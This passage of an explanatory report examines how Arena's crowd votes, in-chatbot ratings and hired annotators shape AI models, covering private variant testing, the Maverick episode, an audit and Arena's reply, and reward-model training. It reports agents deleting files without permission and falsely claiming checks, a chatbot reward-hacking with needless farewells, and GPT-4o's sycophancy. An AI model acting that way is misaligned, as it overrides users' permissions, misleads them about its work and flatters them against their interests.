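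Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models on the platform as a reference. They measured how verdicts drifted for other models and subtracted that drift from the results for each of 18 frequently judged models. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Platforms that retire old models as soon as new ones arrive cannot make this correction.

### Agent Mode and the Alignment Index

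Arena's ranking of AI agents uses data from Agent Mode, where people give models longer tasks. Sacra's *Arena as Default LLM Measurement Layer* lists task success, complaints and how models handle corrections among the signals that Arena tracks. Another signal measures how reliably a model uses the command line, where it types instructions to a computer.

Someone might ask an agent to sort a year of emails about the barking dog into a timeline for the council. Their vote on the finished document could depend on its layout. The new signals also reflect whether the agent had to start again after the person pointed out missing emails. That makes them less sensitive to style, but they won't capture omissions the person never notices. They also still come from Arena's visitors, working on tasks they chose to bring there.

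On 8 October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models using 90,000 real agent sessions. It records harmful or dishonest behaviour, such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have done checks that were never done. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better than older ones, but even leading models failed in serious ways.

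Voters could easily miss some of these failures, or even reward them. An agent's claim that it has tested its work sounds more reassuring than an admission that it hasn't, and the user may have no way to tell when the claim is false.

AI judges can examine more than voters can, but they have their own biases. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI models judging answers preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred them. Since July, Arena has published automatic scores for new models while it waits for enough votes.

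Arena's staff set the criteria for the Alignment Index. Users supply the sessions but don't vote on which behaviour counts as a failure or how serious it is. Later that autumn, Arena also revised its measure of command-line reliability, and many models' scores shifted. It announced the change and published the new definition, so outsiders can at least see what it decided.

Few people would object if an agent were marked down for deleting their files without asking. Other choices, such as how often an agent should stop to ask permission, are closer to matters of taste. A programmer may want it to work through the night without stopping, while someone sorting family photographs may want it to ask before every deletion.

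## How developers choose and tune models to win votes

Developers can fit a model to voters' taste without training it on votes. By the end of development, a company usually has several versions of a new model, made with slightly different training or settings. Singh and colleagues describe these versions as similar in overall performance, with each one better at some tasks. The company has to pick one to release, and it may choose a version because it has a clear lead on a ranking like Arena's.

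Suppose a company has three candidate versions of a model. When asked for a note about a barking dog, the first writes three friendly sentences, the second writes a full page with headings, and the third writes something in between. The company submits all three to Arena under codenames, and the second gets the highest score. If the company releases only that version, its customers will get full pages.

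Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules for such tests. Each unreleased model stays in battles until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model. Developers may test several variants, capacity permitting. No one can stop a test of a released model once it starts, and Arena publishes the score. Arena guarantees only 20% of battles to pairs of public models, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80%.

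Arena presents this to voters as a benefit. According to its FAQ, AI companies compare many versions privately, whereas on Arena the public can "directly influence which models move forward". A codenamed model still has to meet the company's own criteria for release, so a high score doesn't guarantee that it will be released.

### Luck and taste

The variant with the highest score may have been lucky, or voters may prefer it. As more votes come in, any part of its lead that came from luck shrinks, leaving the part that reflects voters' preference.

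Suppose first that a company tests 27 equally good variants. Their scores will still differ, because each variant meets different voters and prompts. If the opponents are evenly matched and no one votes for a tie, the typical error of a score after n votes is:

standard error = (400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n ≈ 347 / √n

With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the middle, so the luckiest variant should score about 13 points more than it deserves. The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives:

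| Equally good variants | Average boost with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

If the winner then collects 3,000 new votes and Arena pools them with the old ones, the 13-point boost falls to about 6 points. If Arena counts only the new votes, the boost disappears on average.

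Now suppose that voters really do like some of the 27 variants more than others, and that their true strengths have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 3,000 votes each, the top scorer would on average come out about 33 points above the group's average. The share of that lead that is real would be:

15² / (15² + 6.3²) = 85%

So about 28 points of the lead would reflect a real preference among voters, and 5 would be luck. With a 28-point lead, voters would choose this variant over an average one 54% of the time, and collecting more votes wouldn't change that.

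How much other people benefit depends on how closely their taste matches the voters'. If the public's preferences among the 27 variants varied as much as the voters' and had a correlation of 0.5 with them, the public would gain about 14 points. With no correlation it would gain nothing, and if it disliked what voters liked, it would get a worse model than one picked at random, even though the Arena score would be the same in all three cases.

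### Llama 4 Maverick

Companies advertise high scores. In November 2025 xAI announced that Grok 4.1 ranked first on Arena with a score of 1483, and a day later Google announced Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 1501. Journalists also use the ranking to check companies' claims. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Futurism's *Leaderboard of Legends* cited the model's third place as evidence that it wasn't the "smartest AI in the world".

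In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on Arena. But the version with that score wasn't the one people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena described the scored version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and hadn't interpreted the rules as Arena expected.

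Arena published more than 2,000 of the customized model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd a few days later. Users found that the customized version was wordier and used more emoji. Its standing fell when Arena adjusted for style and tone, which fits that description.

Meta had clearly tuned a model to please voters, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different one, so the voters' taste influenced Meta's advertising more than the model it released.

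Under a rule Arena later set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a public score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test it again.

### The audit of private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit by Singh and colleagues, appeared later the same month and showed how much private testing companies were doing. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the audit describes as favoured, while others were at Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other research institutions. The project grew out of Cohere's experience in late 2024, when its Aya Expanse model seemed to appear in too few battles. The researchers asked Arena about it and learned that some companies were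 testing several variants privately.

To count these variants, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about who they were. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta, just before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more in Arena's section for images, for a total of 43. The start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none. It isn't clear whether the customized Maverick was the winner among Meta's 27.

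Willison noted that Arena's users enjoy trying new models before anyone else, but the scale of the testing surprised him.

The researchers also looked at how often the top-ranked model changed. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took first place a day later. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have retaken the lead so quickly without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but Google could also have had a newer version ready by chance.

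They then tried the strategy themselves by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary chance, but a company that published only the higher score would still have benefited from it.

Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Two equally good models would score that far apart only about 3% of the time, by a rough calculation from the margins of error. So voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, though Cohere's own tests had not clearly separated the two.

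The audit also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. The maximum was 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Extra battles give the developer more of the voters' prompts to learn from, though they don't raise a score in themselves.

Singh and colleagues demanded that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company could test, for example to three at a time. They also wanted it to retire proprietary and open models in equal proportion, list every model it retires, and choose battles according to which scores are still uncertain.

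### Arena's reply

Arena responded to the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (LMArena) and has revised its rules several times since. The table lists its answers to the main complaints and the rules as of October 2026.

| Complaint | Arena's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only favoured companies could test several variants | Any developer could, and the testing policy had been public since March 2024 | The rules now state this explicitly |
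| Companies can hide poor scores | Arena has always published results only for models the public can use | Nothing |
| Choosing the best variant inflates its score | The boost is small and fades with new votes | Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in |
| Identical models got different scores | The difference was within the margin of error | Nothing |
| Big companies' models appear more often | Visitors want the best models, whoever makes them | Public models typically have equal chances, but Arena allows itself adjustments |
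| Arena retired models without notice | It would explain retirements more clearly | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

LMArena also disputed the audit's count of open models and its experiment in training on Arena data. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including those in the image section, two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI.

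In response to the first complaint, Arena added an explicit statement that everyone could test several variants. This suggests that the old rules did not make the option clear, so a small lab that read them may well not have known about it. Large companies in regular contact with Arena were more likely to find out.

The sharpest disagreement was about how much private testing raises a score. In the text of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but their summary of the same section gives about 100 points from testing 10. LMArena objected that an earlier version of the simulation was unrelated to Arena's data, because the researchers had simply chosen how much the scores varied. LMArena's own simulation gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the simple calculation above.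 Ties make scores vary less, which could explain the difference.

The two estimates are so far apart largely because they measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, describes a simulation of identical models, in which any gain is luck. It argues that choosing a truly stronger variant is legitimate because a benchmark should help select the best model. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the variants differ in strength. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points in their scores. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points.

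Arena seems to be right that luck is a small and temporary problem. But the rest of the gain is an improvement only by the standard of Arena's voters, and calling the winner the best model assumes their standard is the right one. A company that tests 27 variants also gets many more chances to match the voters' taste than one that tests a single variant, even if its models are no better to begin with.

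The rule changes mostly address luck. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. By April 2026 the label applied to any model that voters had tested before release, but the rule no longer specified how many votes a model needed to lose the label.

Arena did not adopt a fixed limit on variants or agree to publish the losing variants' scores. In May 2025 it said that from July it would share all the votes behind the public ranking so that others could reproduce it, but in its 2026 rules it promises only a fraction of the data. Arena's code is public, so outsiders can check its method, but they can't see how many variants a company tried before it found a winner.

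### Who pays for Arena

In September 2025, LMArena began selling *AI Evaluations*, which offered AI developers and other businesses analysis based on its users' feedback. *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, its January 2026 funding announcement, described demand from AI labs for "actionable feedback on how to improve their models", so the service does more than show labs where their models rank.

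In June 2026, Angelopoulos announced that Arena's annualized revenue had passed $100 million, up from about $30 million around the turn of the year. The figure projects the current pace over a full year, so Arena had not yet taken in that much. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that customers pay for what they use, not a recurring subscription. The investment research firm Sacra notes that this makes Arena's growth depend on how actively labs test and release models.

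LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. The January round valued it at $1.7 billion, nearly three times its May valuation, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. On 8 October 2026, it announced another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures. IT之家 also lists Salesforce Ventures and Dell's investment arm among the backers.

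Arena ranks models from companies that pay it. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that this looks like a conflict of interest even if the scoring is sound. The conflict could matter even if Arena never altered a score, because Arena decides how many variants a company may test, how often each model appears and which results stay private. A limit of three variants might make the ranking fairer, but it could also reduce how much testing Arena can sell.

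Arena has promised neutrality since before it had a paid service. In the announcement that McKay quoted in April 2025, the team wrote that the ranking "will never be biased towards (or against) any provider". When the paid service started, TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams* reported that Arena would evaluate all models by the same method and reserve a significant share of its resources for open ones. Arena also argues that its business depends on being independent. A ranking that companies could buy would be worth little to anyone choosing a model, and TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) explains that Arena presents itself to customers as a neutral third party, separate from the labs.

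That argument is fairly convincing about outright favours. If Arena sold one lab a higher rank, the other labs would have good reason to object, and some of them are customers too. The argument is less convincing about rules that suit all the large labs. Private testing lets each of them hide its failures, so none has much reason to complain. It disadvantages small developers who can't produce 27 variants, and readers who see only the winner's score, but neither group is likely to provide much of Arena's revenue.

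### How much the votes decide

The audit is strong evidence that large developers test many variants on Arena, and Arena confirms that it gives them the results. Arena's revenue suggests that customers find its data useful, though the published totals don't separate AI labs from other businesses, or private tests from other services. There is much less evidence on whether companies choose which variant to release based on the votes, and they rarely explain such choices. The clearest case of tuning for votes is Maverick, but the company released a different version for download.

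Developers also test models on coding, mathematics and safety, and they consult their own annotators and users. A candidate that voters love may still fail one of these tests. But adding other tests reduces the voters' influence less than one might expect. Suppose a company chooses among the 27 variants by averaging five unrelated scores, including Arena's, with equal weight and equal spread. The chosen variant would still be about 12 points stronger with voters than a typical candidate, compared with 28 points if votes alone decided. Although votes make up only a fifth of the average, the gain shrinks by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. It would shrink further if the other tests favoured answers that voters dislike.

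Votes probably have the most influence late in development, when the remaining candidates are about equally capable. They may then decide things that coding and mathematics tests hardly measure, such as whether a model writes a note to a neighbour in three sentences or a page. They are unlikely to explain why one company's models write better software than another's. Measuring the effect of votes properly would require a developer to publish the scores of all its candidates for a release and say which one it would have chosen without Arena.

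## How votes and user ratings become training data

Developers can use votes to choose between finished versions of a model, and they can also train models on the votes and the prompts that voters write. Published datasets and technical reports document some of this training, but for the largest companies, outsiders mostly have to infer it from what the companies receive and stand to gain.

### Public collections of votes

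The votes Arena has published are the easiest to trace. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), LMArena's 2025 release of 135,634 votes was still the latest in September 2026, when the votes were more than a year old. The release equals about 1.5% of the number of votes used for Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

The chip maker NVIDIA used some of Arena's votes to train a language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of NVIDIA's open models, lists three sources of training data for this reward model: a "commercially-friendly subset" of Arena's votes, a collection of human preferences called HelpSteer3, and artificial examples about safety. NVIDIA used the same mixture for a later model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).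 Arena's votes have therefore helped train models that anyone can download.

A developer can use voters' judgments and still correct for preferences it doesn't want. In both projects, NVIDIA's engineers adjusted the reward model's scores for length and gave a bonus to concise answers of good quality, which kept answers from growing much longer during training.

Other researchers have used Arena voters' prompts without relying on their votes. *R-Align* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on prompts from an Arena dataset and used the researchers' own reward models to score its answers.

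France's compar:IA also publishes its data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and 778 people had requested access by February 2026. In October 2025, the team surveyed people who had requested access and received 25 replies. Termignon and colleagues report that eight respondents (32%) used the data mostly for training models, six (24%) for research and five (20%) for evaluation. Seventeen respondents (68%) were academics or researchers, and five (20%) represented private companies.

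The survey shows that some people train on compar:IA's data, but 32% is a poor estimate of the share of all its users who do. Respondents chose whether to reply, and a company building a commercial product may have less reason to reply than an academic. The team also can't survey everyone who downloads the files, because the French government's data site offers them without requiring a request.

Licences restrict this route too. compar:IA lets people analyse answers from proprietary models and some open ones, but not train on those answers. NVIDIA's phrase "commercially-friendly subset" suggests that the company faced similar restrictions with Arena's data.

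### How a reward model learns the majority's taste

Suppose 100 people compare the same two notes about the barking dog. Seventy of them always prefer the full page and 30 always prefer the three friendly sentences. If the records don't show who belongs to which group, the reward model can only learn that a person has a 70% chance of preferring the full page. The gap between the two scores will then be:

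r_full − r_short = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

Training can then exaggerate the majority's lead. If the chatbot starts out writing each kind of note half the time, and training finds the best balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is:

chance of full page / chance of short note = e^(0.85 / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty lets the chatbot chase the reward further.

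| β | Full pages after training | Short notes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

With a weak penalty, the 30 people who like short notes almost never get one. They might have been better off if the company had not trained on votes, since the original chatbot gave them a short note half the time.

The effect is worse when most voters prefer an answer that only a minority of the public prefers. In the earlier example, developers cast most of the votes, so A won 56% of them even though 56% of the target population preferred B. If A and B were two styles of answer, a chatbot trained on those votes with β set to 0.1 would use style A about 92% of the time.

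Votes don't record how strongly people feel. If 70 people vote for a full-page note and 30 vote for a brief one, the scores are the same even if the 70 barely notice the difference and the 30 find the full page useless. The reward model can better predict which answer a person will prefer if the prompt contains a clue, such as a request to keep the note brief, or if the developer records something about each rater and trains the model to use it. Arena's public data contains very little information about raters.

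### What developers receive from Arena

Developers can get data from Arena without waiting for a public release. When a company runs a model on its own servers, Arena's prompts arrive there, and according to Singh and colleagues, the company can collect every prompt from its models' battles. Under the rules they examined in 2025, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request 20% of the data from its battles, including the votes.

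This route is well documented for at least one company, Cohere, because its researchers used the prompts Cohere had received in their audit. Companies that test more variants receive more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from testing one variant to three.

Arena's current documents allow it to do much more than collect prompts. Under its *Terms of Use Agreement*, updated in March 2026, visitors grant Arena a perpetual and irrevocable licence to their content and acknowledge that Arena or the outside companies providing the AI models may use it to improve their technology and products. Arena's *Privacy Policy*, updated in July 2026, explicitly allows it to share votes with model developers "for their use in evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". The data can also include whether a visitor highlighted or copied an answer.

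In its April 2026 testing rules, Arena says it shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. The rules no longer give a percentage. Companies that buy Arena's evaluations also receive what LMArena called "representative samples of feedback data" to check the results. Arena says in its FAQ that it removes identifying information before sharing conversations.

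Arena allows developers to train on the data they receive. The documents don't show which companies do so, how many votes each one gets or what effect the votes have. Singh and colleagues think companies are likely using the data to gain an advantage, given how much they care about ranking highly. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on the companies' motives rather than on records of what they did.

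Singh and colleagues also estimated how much of Arena's data each developer received. They had no delivery records, so they based their estimates on how often each developer's models appeared in battles. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, and that these two companies, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%. That was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs.

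The figures are easy to misread because every battle sends the same prompt to two models. The shares for proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models (61.4%, 29.7% and 8.9%) add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of model appearances rather than prompts. If Google's models never faced each other in a battle, its 19.2% share of appearances would mean it received about 38% of prompts.

LMArena objected that an earlier version of the audit had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when Arena's figure was 40.9%. The audit had left out models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose makers don't release everything used to build them. Counting both kinds of open model brings the share to 38.6% (29.7% plus 8.9%), close to Arena's figure. LMArena gave no alternative figures for Google and OpenAI in its reply.

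According to *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025), Arena's organizers also defended the sharing itself, arguing that it helps developers serve the preferences of millions of people and that unequal amounts of data aren't necessarily unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo would prefer Arena to release all the data, so that every developer could learn from it. That would be fairer to small companies but not to people who don't vote, because even more developers could then train their models to suit the same voters.

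### An experiment with Arena data

To find out how much the data might help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Fine-tuning here meant training the model to imitate answers to example prompts. The researchers made three versions, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection, which covered following instructions, several languages, mathematics and code. Each version trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128 examples each.

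The three versions then answered 500 English prompts from ArenaHard, a test built from difficult prompts that people had entered on Arena. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered the same prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The researchers also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
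|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, and most of the improvement came with the first 30%. With 500 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about four points either way, which is too little to explain the difference between the first and last versions. Since MMLU scores didn't rise, Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena and raised the question of overfitting, which means fitting a model to a particular test without improving it in general.

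LMArena replied that the experiment doesn't support any claim about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection to the 112% figure. ArenaHard's ranking of existing models correlates 98.6% with Arena's, but a model could learn to score better with the judge, GPT-4o, without improving as much with voters.

The test prompts also came from the same site as the training examples. Arena users often repeat prompts, so some training examples may have closely resembled test prompts. The result would then tell us less about general ability, though a company training on last month's prompts would have the same advantage on the real Arena.

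Singh and colleagues trained one small model once at each setting, without trying to find the best mixture. They consider their estimate conservative because some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data. But a leading model that already easily beats Llama has less to gain from the same examples, so the effect at a large company could be larger or smaller than their estimate.

MMLU is a weak test of whether the improvement was narrow. A model gets most of its knowledge before fine-tuning, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether it explains things more clearly or writes better letters. Training on Arena examples might have improved the model's writing for everyone, perhaps just because some of the examples were good answers. It would have been more informative to have people who had never used Arena compare the three versions on their own prompts.

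### Imitation prompts and automatic tests

Companies can also learn from Arena without training on its conversations. Singh and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a small sample of real prompts to generate many similar artificial ones. It could also adjust the mix of its other training data based on what people ask, for example by adding more coding problems. Neither method would leave much trace in the finished model, and whether the companies that receive the most Arena data use either one is still conjecture.

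Mixing real and artificial prompts is better documented. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA, for an earlier model, combined artificial prompts with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from LMSYS's sites, to reflect what people really ask. The engineers also had another model answer both kinds of prompts and scored the answers for helpfulness. Answers to the real prompts scored lower, which the engineers took as a sign that real prompts are harder, though vague or meaningless prompts would also lower the scores.

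Voters' taste can also influence models through automatic tests like ArenaHard. A team can run ArenaHard on every experimental version and keep the changes that raise the score, without waiting for votes. This can push a model toward answers that do well on Arena even if no Arena data enters the training set. Researchers often report such scores, and *R-Align* includes results on a newer edition of ArenaHard. It is much less clear how often companies use the scores to decide what to change.

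Researchers have also used live votes to test reward models, which help train chatbots. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), they trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B using different reward models and put them on Arena under anonymous names. Over six days in September 2024, voters cast 12,190 votes on these versions and three standard Llama models. If other teams choose the reward models whose chatbots did best, they pass the voters' preferences on to new models without handling any votes themselves.

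### Ratings inside chatbots

Many chatbots have their own thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Unlike Arena voters, the people who click them judge a single answer, know which product wrote it and usually need the answer for something. Like Arena voters, they are self-selected, and users who are delighted or annoyed are presumably more likely to click than those who got what they needed and left.

Companies have far more of this data than Arena does. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six US developers' privacy policies, concludes that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The review covers chats in general, so it doesn't show how much weight the companies give to ratings.

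Researchers at Meta have published an unusually detailed account of training on user ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that hired experts may not represent the people who use a chatbot. They instead used as a training signal the heart that users of Meta AI can add to an answer, though only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. Answers with a heart counted as positive and all others as negative, although most users who didn't give a heart had probably never thought about the button. The researchers raised the proportion of answers with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples to learn from.

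Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts, so it was good at predicting what the people who give hearts would like. But it often couldn't distinguish true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down proper refusals, since people seldom give a chatbot a heart for refusing.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments, and differed only in the weight given to hearts. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

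| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase, 28%, amounts to 28 more hearts in 100,000 messages. It came from making the chatbot more cheerful with everyone, including the great majority who never give hearts. The rate rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. A person who wanted help with a spreadsheet would have had little influence on the change but would still have got the new tone.

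The farewells arose because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

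Han and colleagues defend hearts as a rough sign of satisfaction, partly because new users who gave hearts more often were more likely to still be active a week or two later. That is useful evidence for a company that wants people to return, but it doesn't show that the answers were good for users, who may also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem on a much larger scale. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

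OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

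OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish results from versions with each change removed, so no one outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

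The trial with users was unlikely to reveal this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people will do well in both the training and the trial.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI was concerned about mental health and emotional dependence.

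Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when users in a trial liked the model. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to invite interested users to try a model early. Those users would also be volunteers, so they could report problems the ratings had missed but wouldn't make the feedback more representative.

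OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from individual answers. Someone may also take months to learn that an encouraging answer was bad advice, and by then they are unlikely to change their rating.

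## Annotators recruited and instructed by developers

OpenAI was paying people to judge its models' answers before Arena existed, and AI companies still buy a lot of this work. Arena's voters choose to visit, bring their own prompts and judge the answers by whatever standard they like, whereas a developer that hires annotators chooses the people, the prompts, the instructions and the checks. This control can make the judgments more careful, but it also gives the developer several ways to make the annotators' judgments resemble its own.

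### How a developer collects judgments

Developers usually begin by screening applicants, asking them to judge some examples and comparing the results with the developers' own judgments or those of experts. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes keeping only the annotators who agree closely with experts. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove people with different taste. Suppose a developer likes short answers and requires 75% agreement. If 40% of the test questions come down to length, an applicant who always prefers the longer answer but otherwise agrees with the developer will score 60% and fail.

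Annotators who pass get written guidelines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected judgments on about 40,000 pairs of answers. In its guidelines, NVIDIA asked people judging code to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles. Someone on Arena who only wants a working script might not care about either.

Annotation guidelines are often unclear. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis that found at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale, in 77% of guidelines from major language-technology conferences. Some developers therefore add a practice round. The team that built *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, gave annotators individual reports and held group discussions so that everyone would interpret the guidelines the same way.

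Annotators' comparisons can record more than a vote does. NVIDIA had three to five annotators judge each pair of answers independently. They said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in a sentence or two. They could reject both answers but couldn't choose a tie. NVIDIA encouraged them to check facts online and banned them from using AI models.

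Developers then check how well annotators agree, often with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, admitted only annotators who reached a kappa of 0.65 in a trial round. Kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 0 meaning no more than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The researchers also planted check questions among 2% of the comments. Anyone who fell below the required level had to stop, retrain and qualify again.

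Such checks work best when an answer is clearly right or wrong. In matters of taste, someone has to decide which answer the annotator should have preferred. Signs of laziness can also mislead. *3DGen-Bench* (2025), which collected judgments of computer-generated 3D objects, treated frequent "tie" and "both bad" verdicts as a possible sign of a lazy annotator. But a person with high standards would also choose "both bad" often.

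In the last step, NVIDIA kept only the three judgments for each pair that agreed most with each other. Suppose five people compare the two notes about the barking dog, and their scores for the full page are +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2. NVIDIA's method would keep the first three and discard the scores of the two people who preferred the short note. It would then average the remaining scores to 1.67 and round to 2, meaning that the full page is "better".

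NVIDIA also dropped any pair on which even the closest three judgments were far apart. After filtering, agreement was 0.89 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. Wang and colleagues credit careful recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. The remaining data are consistent, but the figure doesn't measure how much the annotators agreed before filtering.

### The 40 people behind InstructGPT

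InstructGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and its training was an early example of the kind later chatbots went through. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

OpenAI screened applicants in four ways. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared both with their own labels. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded. Finally, they said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to get a range of backgrounds. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the labels and a grade of 6 out of 7 for the written replies,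 but the final choice was subjective.

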